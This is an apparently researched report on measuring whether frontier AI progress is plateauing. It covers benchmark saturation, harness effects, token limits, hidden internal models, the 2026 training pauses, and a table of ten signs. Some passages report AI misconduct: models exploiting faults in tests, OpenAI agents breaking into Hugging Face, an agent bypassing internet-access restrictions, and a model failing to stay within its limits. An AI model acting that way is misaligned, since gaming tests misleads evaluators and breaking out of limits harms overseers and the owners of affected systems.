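In March 2024, no company had yet released a model trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4, so the flat record was weak evidence that more compute had stopped helping. A better rule would signal a plateau only if the largest training runs had also grown about tenfold since the last clear gain. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, that takes about 17 months.

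### What else can flatten a curve

A saturated benchmark can make companies look as if they have all reached the same limit. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), using data up to March 2026, found that the top five models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, while the same models were 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning. Companies reported most of these scores themselves, but the difference between the two gaps is too large to come from rounding.

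Faulty tests have a similar effect, because they lower the highest possible score. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. Corrections can also make scores jump without any change in the models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, fixed mistakes in the answer keys for its index and stopped marking slow but correct code as a failure. Scores from before and after such a revision aren't comparable.

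A test may also contain no tasks long enough for the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If a model completes nearly every task, the fitted curve can't reliably distinguish a horizon of 40 hours from one of 100. METR has since added longer tasks, but measuring how long an expert needs for a week-long task takes a week of the expert's time, and METR has had to estimate some of the times. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the measured horizon could be up to twice its true value, a difference of 3.6 months of progress at the current pace. If the error grew with the length of the task, it would distort the measured growth rate too.

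Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its tools and memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but 99.9 per cent on the same day with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 scored 61 per cent on average when it had only the tools for the task at hand, and 47 per cent when it had to choose from the tools for every kind of task. Changing the set-up between two generations of models could hide a real improvement or create a false one.

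Token limits create a more systematic error. Newer models generally gain more from a large token budget, so a test with a small fixed budget understates progress more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a limit on time or steps. Evaluators can avoid this error by testing old and new models at the same range of budgets.

Cheating causes a similar problem. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but in a fifth of those passes it exploited a fault in the test. If evaluators count these as failures, its success rate falls to 40 per cent. If b is 0.8 and the effect is similar at other task lengths, the 50 per cent horizon falls from 16 hours to just under 10. That drop equals more than two months of progress at the current pace, even though the model hasn't changed. A company that got better at preventing cheating could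 therefore seem to be making slower progress.

The public doesn't see every model, so it can miss a change of pace. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. TheZvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that this acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's estimate refers to an internal model from a later generation than Mythos 5.2, as TheZvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Secrecy can also hide a plateau, because a company whose internal models had stopped improving could still release better public ones for months.

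### The pauses of 2026

Both leading companies chose to hold back some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside tests of hacking ability and had paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

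OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

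By mid-November, both companies were releasing leading models again. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI may have done much of this model's training before the pause, so the release doesn't prove that all training has resumed.

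So far the pauses have been too short to affect the long trend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a period in which the ECI would normally rise by about 3 points. But if all the leading companies paused for eight months, the twelve-month rule would indicate a plateau even though nobody had reached a technical limit. The count should therefore exclude announced pauses. If only one company pauses, its rivals' models should keep setting records.

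The first models after a long pause would also be informative. They should be close to the old trend line if researchers had kept improving their methods during the pause. If they were far below it, the pause might have held back progress, or progress might already have been slowing when the pause began.

### Ten signs in order of usefulness

The table below lists the two main measures and eight other signs, starting with those that would clearly differ between continued progress, a slowdown and a plateau. The order and the boundaries between the three cases are judgements.

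The third sign is failed training runs. They are direct evidence that scaling has stopped working, but companies rarely publish them, and one failure isn't enough, as GPT-4.5 showed. Failures at several companies, including in reinforcement learning, would be much harder to explain away.

Results on companies' internal research tasks would rank higher among these signs if outsiders had a longer record of them. A newer method tests whether people do research faster with a new model than with an old one. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up the same training program. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or to Claude Fable 5, released four months later. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. In a plateau, this ratio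 would be close to 1 for each new pair of models. However, a single task with a clear measure of success can't represent all research.

A new model that scores higher and costs less is better evidence of progress than a fall in cost alone, because existing abilities can get cheaper during a plateau too. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 72.6 per cent success rate at operating a computer, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

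At least one recent record was expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on its index, with 65 points, but last of 73 models on cost, at $26.54 per task. If all new records came from models this expensive, and cheaper models stopped improving, that would be an early warning of a plateau.

The last three signs are the least useful for telling a plateau from continued progress. Training compute can keep growing after it has stopped helping, so tracking it mainly gives early warning of a compute shortage. AI's share of research work can rise during a plateau as staff learn to use it. Open-weight models can catch up because their developers have improved, even if the leading models are still improving too. By Epoch AI's figures, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, 5 points below the record, and closed models had passed 157 about four months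 earlier.

| Sign | Continued progress | Slowdown | Plateau | Latest value | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rise in the ECI record | About 14 points a year | 5–10 points a year | Less than 5 points a year | About 14 points or more in the past year | 1 year for a stop, 2 for a slowdown |
| 2. METR's 50% time horizon | Doubles every 3–5 months | Doubles every 8–24 months | Doubles once at most | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | 1 year, if the test has long enough tasks |
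| 3. Training runs with ten times the compute | Clear gain in ability | Smaller gain than before | Almost no gain at several companies | No repeated failures known, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 | 1–2 years |
| 4. Best score on new, hard tests | From near 0 to over 50% within a year | The same rise takes several years | Stays near its starting point | ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | 1 year per test |
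| 5. Length of real research tasks at 80% success | Doubles within months | Doubles in a year or more | Stays the same | About 15 minutes at OpenAI up to July 2026, then slow growth | 1–2 years |
| 6. Research speed with a new model compared with an old one | Well above 1 | Slightly above 1 | About 1 | 1.8 in one pilot, for models four months apart | 1 year of repeated tests |
| 7. Score and cost together | Higher scores at the same or lower cost | Higher scores mostly at higher cost | Same scores at lower cost | 5.2 points more for under a third of the cost, by OpenAI's account | 2–3 releases |
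| 8. Growth of training compute | About fivefold a year | About 1.4- to 3-fold a year | Could be fast or slow | About fivefold a year since 2020 | 1–2 years |
| 9. Share of research work that AI leads | Rises quickly | Rises slowly | May keep rising for a while | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | 2 years or more |
| 10. Gap between open-weight and closed models on the ECI | Stays about the same | Narrows slowly | Nearly closes | About 5 points in July 2026 | 1 year or more |
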